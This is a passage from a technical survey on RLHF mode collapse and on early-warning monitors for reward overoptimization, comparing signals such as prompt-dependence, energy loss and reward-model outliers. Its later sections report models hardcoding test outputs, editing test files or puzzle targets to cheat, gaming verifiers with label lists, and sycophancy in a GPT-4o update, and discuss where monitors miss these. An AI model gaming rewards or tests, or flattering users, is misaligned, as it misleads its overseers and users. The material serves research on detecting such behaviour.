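Here r_true is the response's actual usefulness, and the second term measures how typical the response is, using its probability under the base model. A positive α means raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful responses.

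To estimate α, the team took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal ratings for correctness. Raters still tended to find the more typical response more helpful, and the team estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Some of this could be a preference for clear writing, since equally correct answers can be easier or harder to follow.

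Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y)/β ), where γ = 1 + α/β.

The exponent γ is greater than 1, so probability shifts from unlikely responses to likely ones. Suppose the reference model produces four equally good jokes about coffee, one of them 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6. The most common joke goes from twice as likely as each of the others to 2⁶ = 64 times as likely, and the policy produces it 96% of the time.

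Whether this counts as a reward error depends on what people want. If familiarity is part of what makes a joke good, the reward is right. If raters just find familiar text easier to approve, their judgements are a flawed proxy for what people want, and training the reward model better would not fix that.

The formula sharpens the distribution for each prompt separately, so a policy that always tells the most typical coffee joke will tell a different joke about octopuses. The exception is when the most typical response is generic. Suppose the reference model answers every question with "That depends." 20% of the time and with each of eight answers specific to that question 10% of the time. If raters found all nine equally useful, the same γ would raise the generic reply to 89% on every question. Typicality bias can therefore lead to prompt-independence, but only if the true reward does little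 to favour specific answers.

The optimal policy can also lack variety when the reward is entirely correct. If β is small and an accurate reward rates one good poem slightly above another, the optimal policy can almost never produce the second.

Equal rewards don't guarantee variety either, because they preserve the reference model's relative probabilities of correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the KL penalty's direction does not generally solve the problem, because common settings still lead to a concentrated optimum. Their remedy, MARA, changes the rewards so that the optimum has several peaks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly concludes that, in reinforcement learning generally, maximizing average reward can by itself concentrate a policy on a few of many comparably good outcomes.

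Much of the loss of variety can happen before preference training starts. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly released 70-billion-parameter model. Variety was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimization. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that even the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's can reduce variety, and that high-temperature sampling does not remove the effect.

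### Observations that separate the two

Mode-collapsed models still respond to changes in the request, so changing it can help distinguish mode collapse from prompt-independent outputs. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. On creative writing, this made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. For the Tulu model after preference training, it raised the variety of poems from 10.8% to about 30%.

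Schaeffer and colleagues tried instructions such as to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Under the strongest instructions, the most common idea fell from 48% to 34–35% of classifiable responses. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, and many more responses were too unclear to classify. Even so, a policy that ignored its prompt would not have changed in this way.

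The test has to use prompts similar to those that caused concern, because a policy that answers 0 to every science question may still write a varied list of jokes on request.

| Observation | Mode collapse | Prompt-independent output |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated responses to one prompt are nearly identical | Yes | Sometimes, but not in template collapse |
| Total variety over all prompts falls | Yes | Usually |
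| Responses to different prompts are as similar as responses to one prompt | No | Yes |
| One answer dominates on questions with different correct answers | No | Yes, if the final answer has stopped varying |
| A relevant change to the request changes the response | Yes | Hardly |

Distinguishing mode collapse from prompt-independent outputs requires examples from more than one prompt. Zhang and colleagues print three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye,". In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. This could be the model's usual continuation of that opening alone, or Elara could also appear in its stories about bears and lighthouses.

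Sampling one response to each of 200 prompts would reveal an answer that the policy gives to everything, but it would miss a policy that always names California when asked for a state and apple when asked for a fruit. Sampling ten responses to each of 20 prompts also requires 200 responses and can reveal both patterns.

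## Does dependence on the prompt fall before quality does?

A fall in dependence on the prompt is most useful if it comes while there is still time to stop the run and keep a good checkpoint. *RAGEN-2* (Wang et al.) reports such an early fall in language models trained to act as agents. But the rewards in that study were largely correct, and nobody seems to have published the same measurement for a policy that exploits a faulty reward.

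### What counts as early

An early warning sign has to change before quality drops. It also has to be measurable without true labels, because an engineer with plenty of labels could track quality directly. It should rarely appear in healthy runs, since every false alarm interrupts training that was going well.

Measuring the lead time requires choosing the step at which the failure began. In the majority-vote run on DAPO, for example, an alarm at step 800 would have come after the best checkpoint, even if the policy was not yet answering 1 to every problem. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict reward hacking before training starts, defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward. Quality may have dropped well before then. *SimHack* also finds that the starting rate of exploitation does not determine the onset. A policy that rarely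 exploits the reward at first can discover a trick and amplify it quickly, so a reassuring measurement at step 0 is weak evidence of how the policy will behave at step 500.

A warning based on prompt dependence has to outperform a rule that stops a run when quality falls. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a computing platform on which 60% of the RLHF runs overoptimize and the rest stay healthy. Their rule, which stops a run after two consecutive drops in an external quality score, caught 99.3% of the overoptimized runs and stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss caught 38.3% of the overoptimized runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off in both kinds.

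These figures are probably optimistic, since the simulated failures all follow the same rise and fall. The rule is also late because it waits for a second drop. With an evaluation after every 15% of the run, that drop comes more than 15% of the run after the peak. A leading signal would have to shorten that delay or reduce the evaluation needed, without raising many more false alarms.

### Puzzles, mathematics and web shopping

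Wang and colleagues trained agents on seven tasks:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
- FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid with holes and occasionally slips.
- MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics questions that allows retries for half the previous reward.
- Countdown, in which the agent combines given numbers to reach a target.
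- SearchQA, WebShop and DeepCoder, which involve searching for answers, shopping on a simulated website and writing programs.

The team mainly used Qwen2.5-3B, but also tried versions from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a Llama model and a model that accepts images. They used four training algorithms, including GRPO and PPO (the standard algorithm for RLHF). Training ran for up to 400 updates, each based on 128 attempts, and the team measured success on 512 separate prompts per task.

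Without any intervention, the mutual information between the prompt and the agent's reasoning fell early in training, and success fell later. Entropy given the prompt stayed high throughout. Falling mutual information with high entropy is the pattern of template collapse. The main measure of mutual information was retrieval accuracy, and five other versions of the measure also fell early.

This is direct evidence that dependence on the prompt falls before success does, and measuring that dependence requires no true labels. But the evidence consists of training curves, and the paper doesn't report how many updates separated the two drops or how often dependence fell without a later loss of success. An engineer would need both numbers to set an alarm.

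### Why similar rewards could erase the prompt

Their explanation starts from the weak training signal on prompts where all the attempts earn similar rewards. The team prove a bound on the part of the expected update that comes from the reward:

‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R|x) · √E[ ‖s‖² ].

Here g_task(x) is the reward's contribution to the update for prompt x, Var(R|x) is the variance of reward across attempts at that prompt, and s is the gradient of an attempt's log-probability. The bound is zero when all attempts at the prompt earn the same reward.

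The rest of the update comes from regularization terms that don't use the reward, here the KL penalty and a small entropy bonus. When Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the reward's part of the gradient grew with the variance, while the regularization part stayed the same size. Regularization therefore makes up a larger share of the update on prompts whose responses earn similar rewards. They argue that it pushes the policy towards reasoning that would suit any prompt.

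The entropy bonus could reduce dependence on the prompt. If it increases the variety of responses to each prompt more than the variety of responses overall, the mutual information between prompts and responses must fall.

The KL penalty is harder to fit into this account because it pulls the policy towards the reference model's response to each prompt, and those responses do depend on the prompt. The paper's appendix proves that a policy kept close enough to the reference model also keeps nearly the same mutual information. In the training curves, mutual information stayed stable in runs with entropy or KL regularization as the intervention, but fell in the run without filtering. These results are hard to reconcile with regularization being the main cause.

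Sampling noise is another possible cause. The team found sizeable reward gradients even on prompts where the variance was near zero and the gradient carried almost no useful signal. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the spread of the rewards, which magnifies small accidental differences. This noise could reduce the policy's sensitivity to the prompt without pushing the policy in any particular direction.

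### Keeping the prompts with varied rewards

If the explanation is right, training on prompts with varied rewards should help, whatever erases the information. The team's filter ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their variances add up to at least 90% of the batch's total. Suppose eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 3, 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The top three add up to 14, just over 90% of the total of 15.4, so the filter discards the other five.

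With PPO and the main model, the filter raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. It made almost no difference on MetaMathQA and Countdown, where success was already above 90%. The average over tasks improved for every algorithm and model tested, although some results got worse, such as FrozenLake with GRPO.

The best test of the cause is a four-way ablation on Sokoban. At every step, the team sorted the prompts into quarters by reward variance, and each of four runs trained on only one quarter:

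| Prompts used for training | Range of reward variance | Success | Information measure | Entropy measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Success roughly halves where the variance drops to nearly zero, and the information measure falls too. Entropy shows no such pattern. The team set the variance rather than just observing it, so this is better evidence than a correlation. But there were only four runs, all on one kind of puzzle, and the quarters probably also differ in difficulty, because variance is low on puzzles that the policy always or never solves.

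In another experiment, success and mutual information both fell as FrozenLake's movements became more random. The filter stopped helping when 80% or more of the moves were random, presumably because differences in reward then mostly reflected luck.

### A weak signal is not an exploited reward

In these experiments, the policy did not earn undeserved reward. The agents were rewarded for putting boxes on targets in Sokoban and for giving the correct answer in MetaMathQA. When their performance dropped, the reward dropped too, so an engineer could have seen the damage on an ordinary reward curve. In reward overoptimization, the proxy reward keeps rising while quality falls, so an independent warning would be especially valuable.

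The result may also not carry over. A stock phrase spreads because attempts that contain it earn more than attempts that don't, so rewards must vary while it spreads. If a share p of the attempts at a prompt use the phrase and earn 1, and the others earn 0, the variance is p(1 − p). The variance peaks when half of the attempts use the phrase and then falls to zero as the rest adopt it, so a drop to low variance would come late in the spread. A filter that keeps prompts with varied rewards would select the prompts on which the phrase is spreading fastest.

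Mutual information can also start to fall only after quality does. In the earlier two-prompt example, it kept rising long after accuracy had peaked, because training was also removing errors in which the model mistook one prompt for the other.

Once every attempt uses the same phrase, an exploited reward and a weak signal both show low variance and low information, so you can't tell from the final state alone which came first.

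### Does the measure predict success in the paper's own tables?

Even for agents with correct rewards, success and the information measure sometimes moved in opposite directions. One filter kept all eight prompts but only the 64 of 128 attempts with the highest and lowest rewards. With it, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. An alarm based on that measure would have gone off in the run with the higher success rate.

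The gain may be noise, because the paper's tables give best success rates of 12.9%, 15.6% and 17% for what look like similar Sokoban runs without a filter, a spread about as large as the gain. Even if it is, a monitor should not report a drastic loss in a run that did at least as well as the baseline.

A larger set of Sokoban runs has similar exceptions. For each run, the team recorded the best success rate, the retrieval accuracy at that moment, and whether success ever fell below 1%, which they count as a collapse. These are five of the runs:

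| How the team selected prompts | Best success | Retrieval accuracy | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 17% | 0.54 | Yes |
| By response length | 16% | 0.91 | Yes |
| By total reward | 24% | 0.80 | Yes |
| By reward variance, keeping 90% of the total | 38% | 0.84 | No |
| By reward variance, keeping prompts with at least a fifth of the maximum | 45% | 0.36 | No |

The run with the highest retrieval accuracy had the lowest success and collapsed, while the run with the lowest accuracy had the highest success and remained stable.

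Of the twelve distinct settings in the full set, seven were stable and five collapsed, which gives 35 pairs of one stable and one collapsed run. The stable run had higher retrieval accuracy in 19 pairs, close to the 17.5 expected by chance. The level of retrieval accuracy at peak success, a natural time to want a warning, therefore gave almost no warning of collapse. The stable run had lower entropy in 25 pairs, but twelve runs are too few to conclude that entropy is the better monitor. A measurement at peak success also cannot show a later decline.

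### What a correlation of 0.39 allows

Wang and colleagues also compared runs with different strengths of KL penalty, entropy bonus and filtering. The best version of their information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly lower success.

If information and success roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.39 means that, of two runs, the one with more information is also the more successful about 63% of the time. A run with below-median information also has a 63% chance of below-median success, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. This is accurate enough to decide which of twenty runs to inspect first, but not nearly accurate enough to stop a run automatically.

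The correlation may also overstate how well information predicts success on its own. The filter raises both, so runs with different amounts of filtering would show some correlation even if information did not predict success among runs with the same settings. And the correlation compares different runs, while an early warning depends on changes within one run. A warning based on the drop from a run's own starting level might work better, but the team give no false-alarm rate for such a rule.

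### Energy loss in preference-trained models

The closest evidence from runs where the policy exploited the reward concerns a signal other than dependence on the prompt. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on dialogue and summarization, using reward models fitted to human preferences. With ordinary PPO, the policy's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, fell late in training.

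They define the energy loss of a network layer as

ΔE(x) = ‖h_in(x)‖₁ − ‖h_out(x)‖₁,

where h_in and h_out are the lists of numbers that enter and leave the layer, and ‖·‖₁ adds up their absolute values. For a whole response, they average over its tokens. Energy loss in the final layer rose gradually during training, and it rose most in responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking. GPT-4's labels agreed with human ones more than 95% of the time.

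The team connect energy loss to the prompt with a theorem:

I(X;Y) ≤ (1/2σ²) · E[ (ΔE(X) + α)² ] + log √(2πσ²).

I(X;Y) is the mutual information between prompt and response, σ is a positive constant, and α is the average size of the layer's output minus the average size of its input. They infer that as energy loss rises towards −α, the bound tightens, so the response can depend less on the prompt. Above −α the bound loosens again, and they acknowledge that the effect there is unknown.

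The theorem gives weaker support than it seems to. α is defined as the negative of the average energy loss, so the expectation in the bound is the variance of energy loss across prompts. If energy loss rose by the same amount on every prompt, the bound would not change. An upper bound can also fall without the mutual information falling. Another of the team's theorems, in which the size of the final layer's output limits the dependence on the prompt, may be more relevant. They found that most of the rise in energy loss came from a shrinking output.

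Their measurements are more persuasive. They scored how much better a model predicts a response when it can see the context. This score is similar to the likelihood comparison used for mutual information. Responses with excessive energy loss scored lower, which suggests that the responses of some policies trained on preferences do depend less on the prompt as the policies exploit the reward.

Energy loss climbs from the start of training, even while quality is still improving, so an engineer would need a threshold to use it as an alarm. The main results include no threshold and do not compare when an alarm would sound with when quality peaks, so they do not establish a lead time.

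Miao and colleagues mainly use energy loss as a penalty, reducing the reward in proportion to how far energy loss has moved from its value in the starting model. On one set of instructions, GPT-4 preferred the Llama3-8B policy trained with this penalty in 68% of comparisons and the one trained without it in 12%. That supports a connection between energy loss and quality. But once training penalizes a signal, the policy can learn to keep it low, so the signal no longer provides an independent warning.

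### Outliers in the reward model's representation

*InfoRM* (2024), by some of the same researchers, introduced a reward model that compresses each prompt and response into a small vector, which should keep whatever predicts human preference and discard the rest. It also proposed using these vectors to detect overoptimization.

The successor, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, turns this into a number. It uses the vectors of responses from before reinforcement learning to estimate a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the entries vary together. A new response with vector s then has the squared distance

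d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The method flags a response if a distance that large would arise less than 1% of the time among the earlier responses, assuming their vectors are normally distributed. The monitor is the share of flagged responses, which should be about 1% for a healthy policy. This makes it easier to interpret than energy loss.

In runs against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Win rates judged by GPT-4 declined late in training in the same kind of runs. The main text doesn't say which change came first. It says the jump coincided with the appearance of outliers, which is true by definition because the monitor counts outliers. The team propose using the jump as a trigger for early stopping.

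The method also requires the special reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. A policy could move far from its starting point by writing better answers, and a stock refusal that the starting model already used often might not appear as an outlier.

Both lines of work use GPT-4 to label hacked responses and judge overall quality. If GPT-4 mislabels some style as exploitation, both results will contain the same error.

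### Predicting failure one checkpoint ahead

Abahana tested more directly whether reward hacking can be predicted, in a small setup with GPT-2-scale policies and 64 prompts. For each prompt, he compared the responses at successive checkpoints and counted a change as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while Claude's rating fell. He then used a statistical model to try to predict these changes from information available at the earlier checkpoint, including the reward, two judges' ratings, KL divergence, length and repetition.

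In pairs where only one change turned out to be reward hacking, the model ranked that change higher 82% of the time. It did much worse as an alarm because only 6.6% of the changes in the test data were reward hacking. The published rates imply that it flagged 30 of the 38 cases of reward hacking and raised 150 false alarms, five for every correct one. Abahana recommends using it to choose responses for closer review.

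Some of this success may be a statistical artifact. The strongest predictor was a high rating from Claude at the earlier checkpoint, and a low reward-model score also raised the predicted risk. By chance alone, a response with an unusually high rating and an unusually low reward is likely to get a lower rating and a higher reward at the later checkpoint, which meets the definition of reward hacking. The test data also contained the same prompts and training runs as the data used to fit the model, so the result doesn't show that the warning would work on a new run.

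More repetition was associated with a slightly lower predicted risk, contrary to what one might expect. But Abahana measured repetition within a response, and none of his predictors compared responses to different prompts, so the study doesn't show whether prompt-independence would have helped predict risk.

### How the cheaper monitors compare

KL divergence, response length and reward are easy to measure in almost every run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning, reports that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The signs include entropy falling from about 0.4 towards 0.05, the spread of rewards shrinking and KL divergence spiking. The guide recommends setting a threshold for each before the run begins.

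This is the most specific lead time in any of these sources, but it measures time until the reward falls, and an overoptimized policy may keep its high reward to the end. The source also gives the range as a rule of thumb and doesn't report how many healthy runs crossed the same thresholds. In the agent experiments, entropy stayed high while the reasoning lost its connection to the prompt, so the entropy threshold would have missed that failure.

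*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that reward and KL curves cannot reveal overoptimization even when combined, because the reward rises as intended and the divergence stays within its limit. This holds for gradual overoptimization. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score followed a predictable curve as KL divergence grew, but finding the peak required the gold scores. Sudden collapses are easier to see. KL divergence rose sharply in the run that ended in "Thought Process:", and in the DAPO run it jumped together with the vote reward. Those jumps came at about the time of the collapse, so they can help an engineer decide to stop a ruined run but come too late to prevent the damage.

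Length is an even less specific sign. It dropped abruptly when policies trained on process rewards began to give empty answers, but Wang and colleagues found that reasoning became shorter in all eight of their training setups, including Sokoban with the filter that preserved mutual information. Miao and colleagues found that penalizing length did not fully prevent a late decline in quality, because it did nothing about excessive caution.

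| Signal | Extra cost | Reported lead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the prompt | Scoring each response under the batch's other prompts | Falls before success, number of steps not given | Tested with largely correct rewards |
| Spread of rewards on each prompt | Almost none | 30–100 steps before the reward breaks | Also shrinks as a healthy policy masters its prompts |
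| KL divergence | Scoring responses with the reference model | 30–100 steps before the reward breaks | Cannot locate the quality peak by itself |
| Response length | None | Not measured | Falls in healthy runs too |
| Jump in reward | None | Not measured | Real progress can look the same |
| Energy loss | Two sums per token | Not measured | Rises throughout training |
| Outliers in the reward model | A specially trained reward model | Not measured | Measures change, not sameness across prompts |
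| Abahana's combined predictor | Ratings from two judges | One checkpoint | Five false alarms for each correct one |
| Two drops in an external score | Repeated evaluations | None, since it follows the peak | Needs a trusted measure of quality |

These comparisons leave out counting recurring phrases, which can reveal a spreading template before mutual information visibly falls. In the idealized training run from the two-prompt example, with the same step size, a phrase worth half a point more than every other response takes about 100 steps to grow from 2% to 20% of responses. If an engineer would notice the phrase at 2% but the fall in mutual information only at 20%, counting phrases would reveal the problem about 100 steps earlier. This assumes the engineer was counting all phrases, not just those already under suspicion.

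## When does the sign mislead?

A monitor that flags every recurring phrase will flag many harmless ones, and may miss a run in which the model exploits the reward differently on each prompt. Two rates describe such a monitor, as they do a medical test: its sensitivity, the share of overoptimized runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of other runs it flags.

How likely an alarm is to be correct also depends on how common overoptimization is. In the first section's example, one run in ten overoptimized. The invented counts below extend that example to other rates, assuming 1,000 runs, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

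| Overoptimized runs (invented) | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed runs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 100 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 2 | 7% |

Nobody seems to have measured the two rates for a monitor of prompt dependence. Overoptimization is much more common in some settings than in others, so the same alarm is better evidence of it in a run against a judge that is easy to fool than in a run with an exact answer checker. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against one judge collapsed, mostly to empty responses. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on puzzles with an editable test file, two learned to cheat. Both experiments used rewards with a known weakness, so ordinary runs probably fail less often.

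### Repetition that does no harm

Developers want some repetition, such as boxed final answers or a house style without bullet points. If the style is new, the share of responses that follow it can rise from almost zero to almost 100% during training, just as the share containing a stock phrase does in a collapse. Engineers can list the intended patterns before the run and exclude them from the count.

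A good policy may give nearly the same refusal to every test prompt if they all ask how to build a weapon. Adding harmless prompts with similar vocabulary helps to separate good refusals from bad ones. Lambert gives the example of early chat models that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. He warns against blaming the training method alone for such refusals, because system prompts and separate safety filters also affect what users see. A stock reply from a filter does not come from the policy, so it is no evidence about the policy's reward.

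Narrow training sets produce another kind of harmless repetition. If every problem is a sum of decimals, the same opening steps suit all of them, and a policy that has learned those steps will repeat them.

### Python in most of the answers

The best-measured example of a spreading habit comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with five different rewards. One was given for correct answers, one for matching the starting model's majority answer, one for answers known to be wrong, and one for putting anything in a box. The fifth was given at random.

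Before training, 65% of the model's responses on MATH-500 contained Python code. The model had no way to run the code, so it predicted the output itself. After 150 steps, the picture was as follows:

| Reward | Accuracy | Responses with Python code |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.4% | 65.0% |
| Correct answer | 78.2% | 47.4% |
| Starting model's majority answer | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Wrong answer | 73.6% | 86.0% |
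| Anything in a box | 71.4% | 93.2% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82.0% |

All five policies had improved, so an alarm based on the spread of Python would have given a false warning about quality. It would have gone off even when the reward was for correct answers, because code use rose sharply before it fell.

Still, the alarm would have given some information about the reward, because the three rewards that didn't favour correct answers led to the three highest shares of code. The box reward may also have started to reduce accuracy later. Its published gain after 300 steps implies an accuracy of 63.2%, about 8 points lower than at step 150.

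A likelihood-based measure would probably have missed the habit altogether, since each program contains numbers from its own problem.

Whether the habit of writing code is useful depends on the model. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60.9% of the problems on which it wrote code and 28.0% of the others. (One table in the paper gives the second figure as 35.0%, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B did worse with code (39.9%) than without it (61.5%).

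Those comparisons could partly reflect which problems the models wrote code for, so Shao and colleagues made each model begin with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 19.4.

They also rewarded responses only for containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its responses, and its accuracy improved. In the decimal-arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that accepted any response containing "python" reduced accuracy to 2% or less, so counting uses of the word would not have distinguished the two outcomes.

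### What the later challenges change

Later studies dispute what the accuracy gains mean. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the benchmark problems. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that training with spurious rewards activates memorized answers.

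Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that contamination is not the whole explanation. They found similar gains under random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, although they too relied mainly on MATH-500. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* cautions that large gains from random rewards may not reflect improved capability.

The original study also included AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data. On those problems, the rewards for things other than correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The runs support the claim that a habit can spread across most prompts without a large loss of quality, but they don't establish that spreading the Python habit made the model better at mathematics.

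It is also unclear why a random reward would spread any habit. GRPO clips each update, which limits the proportion by which it can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours habits that are already common. In their runs without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance. Chen and colleagues, however, calculate that this bias is too small to teach the policy anything useful, and find that clipping instead makes the policy more deterministic.

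Under either explanation, a habit can become more common even though it never earned a higher reward. A weak reward signal, discussed in the previous section, can also cause repetition without exploitation.

### Agreement with each user

Sycophantic outputs exploit a reward but vary with the prompt, because they follow each user's stated view. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

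The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations raised no serious concern, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28.

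This looks like overoptimization, because users' approval stayed high while the model became worse by OpenAI's own standards. However, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't report results from a training run without the new reward or show how quality changed over training.

A monitor of prompt dependence could miss sycophancy. Suppose many users submit the same business plan, and half say they think it is good while half say they think it is bad. The mutual information between the user's opinion and the policy's verdict is zero if the policy always gives the same verdict, and 0.53 bits if it agrees with the user 90% of the time. Becoming sycophantic therefore makes the verdict depend more on the prompt, and a monitor set to detect a fall in mutual information would register an improvement.

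A better test is to reverse the user's stated opinion, keep the facts the same and count how often the model's verdict changes. Counting phrases might still catch flattery that uses stock wording. OpenAI published no such count, though it says some testers were concerned about the model's tone and style.

### Programs fitted to each task's tests

A model that writes code can also exploit a reward differently on each prompt, by writing a program that stores the answers to the tests included with the problem instead of solving the general problem. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 responses from a model trained by reinforcement learning, four for each of 175 competitive programming problems. In 56 of the responses, the program contained memorized sample inputs and outputs. Another four responses gave a constant or similarly crude guess.

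Of these 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test, and those 59 make up 44% of the 134 responses that failed overall. The stored values come from each problem's own samples, so searching for text shared across problems would probably miss these programs. Only the crude guesses are likely to repeat from one problem to another.

The X-Coder team conclude that the habit added almost nothing to the benchmark score. The inspection therefore shows prompt-specific cheating, but not that training had gone past its best point. The habit also occurs in a commercial model. According to an Anthropic passage quoted in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, the model occasionally returned the values that tests expected instead of writing a general solution.

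Khalifa and colleagues found two models that exploited the same task in different ways. Both models could edit the arithmetic puzzle as well as its test file. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had first been trained to imitate some cheating cheated on the task, it almost always made the test return True. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without that training cheated on 60.7% of problems, always by changing the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

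Counting phrases would quickly expose the edited test but could miss the new target, which can differ from puzzle to puzzle. An engineer who thought to look for edits to the target could still count them. A monitor's sensitivity therefore depends on both the flaw in the reward and the exploit the policy happens to find.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows a prompt-specific exploit developing during training. In its tasks, the model gets descriptions of several trains, along with which ones go east, and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car." The verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right labels for those trains, so a list of the eastbound trains also passes.

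Their test is to rename the trains and cars consistently and score the same answer again. A genuine rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They trained two copies of one model, rewarding one with the original verifier and the other with a verifier that applied the renaming. The gap between the scores before and after renaming appeared partway through training and kept growing with the original verifier, but stayed close to zero with the renaming verifier.

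The exploit varies with the prompt only as far as the labels do. If every task used the same names and put the eastbound trains first, one fixed list could pass them all. In an earlier experiment, a verifier accepted nearly correct decimals that were also specific to each problem.

### Repetition that may not be shared

Output can also be useless and repetitive without any phrase being common to all prompts. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a method in which a student model writes its own responses and a fixed teacher model scores every token. The update weight for a token is

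A = log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π_student(token | text so far).

The teacher's probabilities thus act as a proxy reward. In one setting, the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the student a 1.7-billion-parameter one. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses to AIME problems reached the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's responses reached its limit, and none were severely repetitive.

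The fault was visible before training, when the 10% of the student's responses that the teacher scored highest were almost never correct, and many were overlong or repetitive. Training only on responses that finished within the length limit raised the final average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 10.2% to 13.2%.

It is still unknown whether the repeated text depends on the problem. Cui and colleagues print three initial responses that the teacher scored highly. A question about a walk gets "T 10" more than 2,000 times, one about a sequence of fractions gets lines reading ".slfwith", and one about a divided disk gets "newVal" with a Chinese character. The strings differ, but with only one response per problem, the differences may be due to chance. A policy that ignores the prompt and repeats a random string on each attempt would produce the same variety.

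The team's similarity measure compares responses to the same problem and shows them becoming much more alike during training. The team don't compare responses to different problems. Extracting the repeated string from several samples per problem would settle whether the string depends on the problem.

A search for phrases common to many prompts could miss this failure, but counting the responses that reach the length limit would reveal it at once.

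### Could the measure become part of the reward?

Developers might try to prevent collapse by adding a bonus for dependence on the prompt. None of these studies tests such a bonus against reward overoptimization, so the arguments for and against it remain untested. In the closest experiment, described earlier, which rewarded mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, deliberate exploitation was rare.

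The policy could learn to restate the prompt, which inflates every version of the measure. For example, it could copy out the problem, add "Thought process:" and stop. Lambert traces overoptimization to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people optimize for it, and the same could happen to a measure of prompt dependence.

If the bonus measured only the final answer, the policy couldn't earn it by restating the problem, but it could copy the first number in each question instead. The bonus would also penalize correct answers when many problems have the same solution. And it could encourage sycophancy, since agreeing with each user's opinion makes responses more dependent on the prompt.

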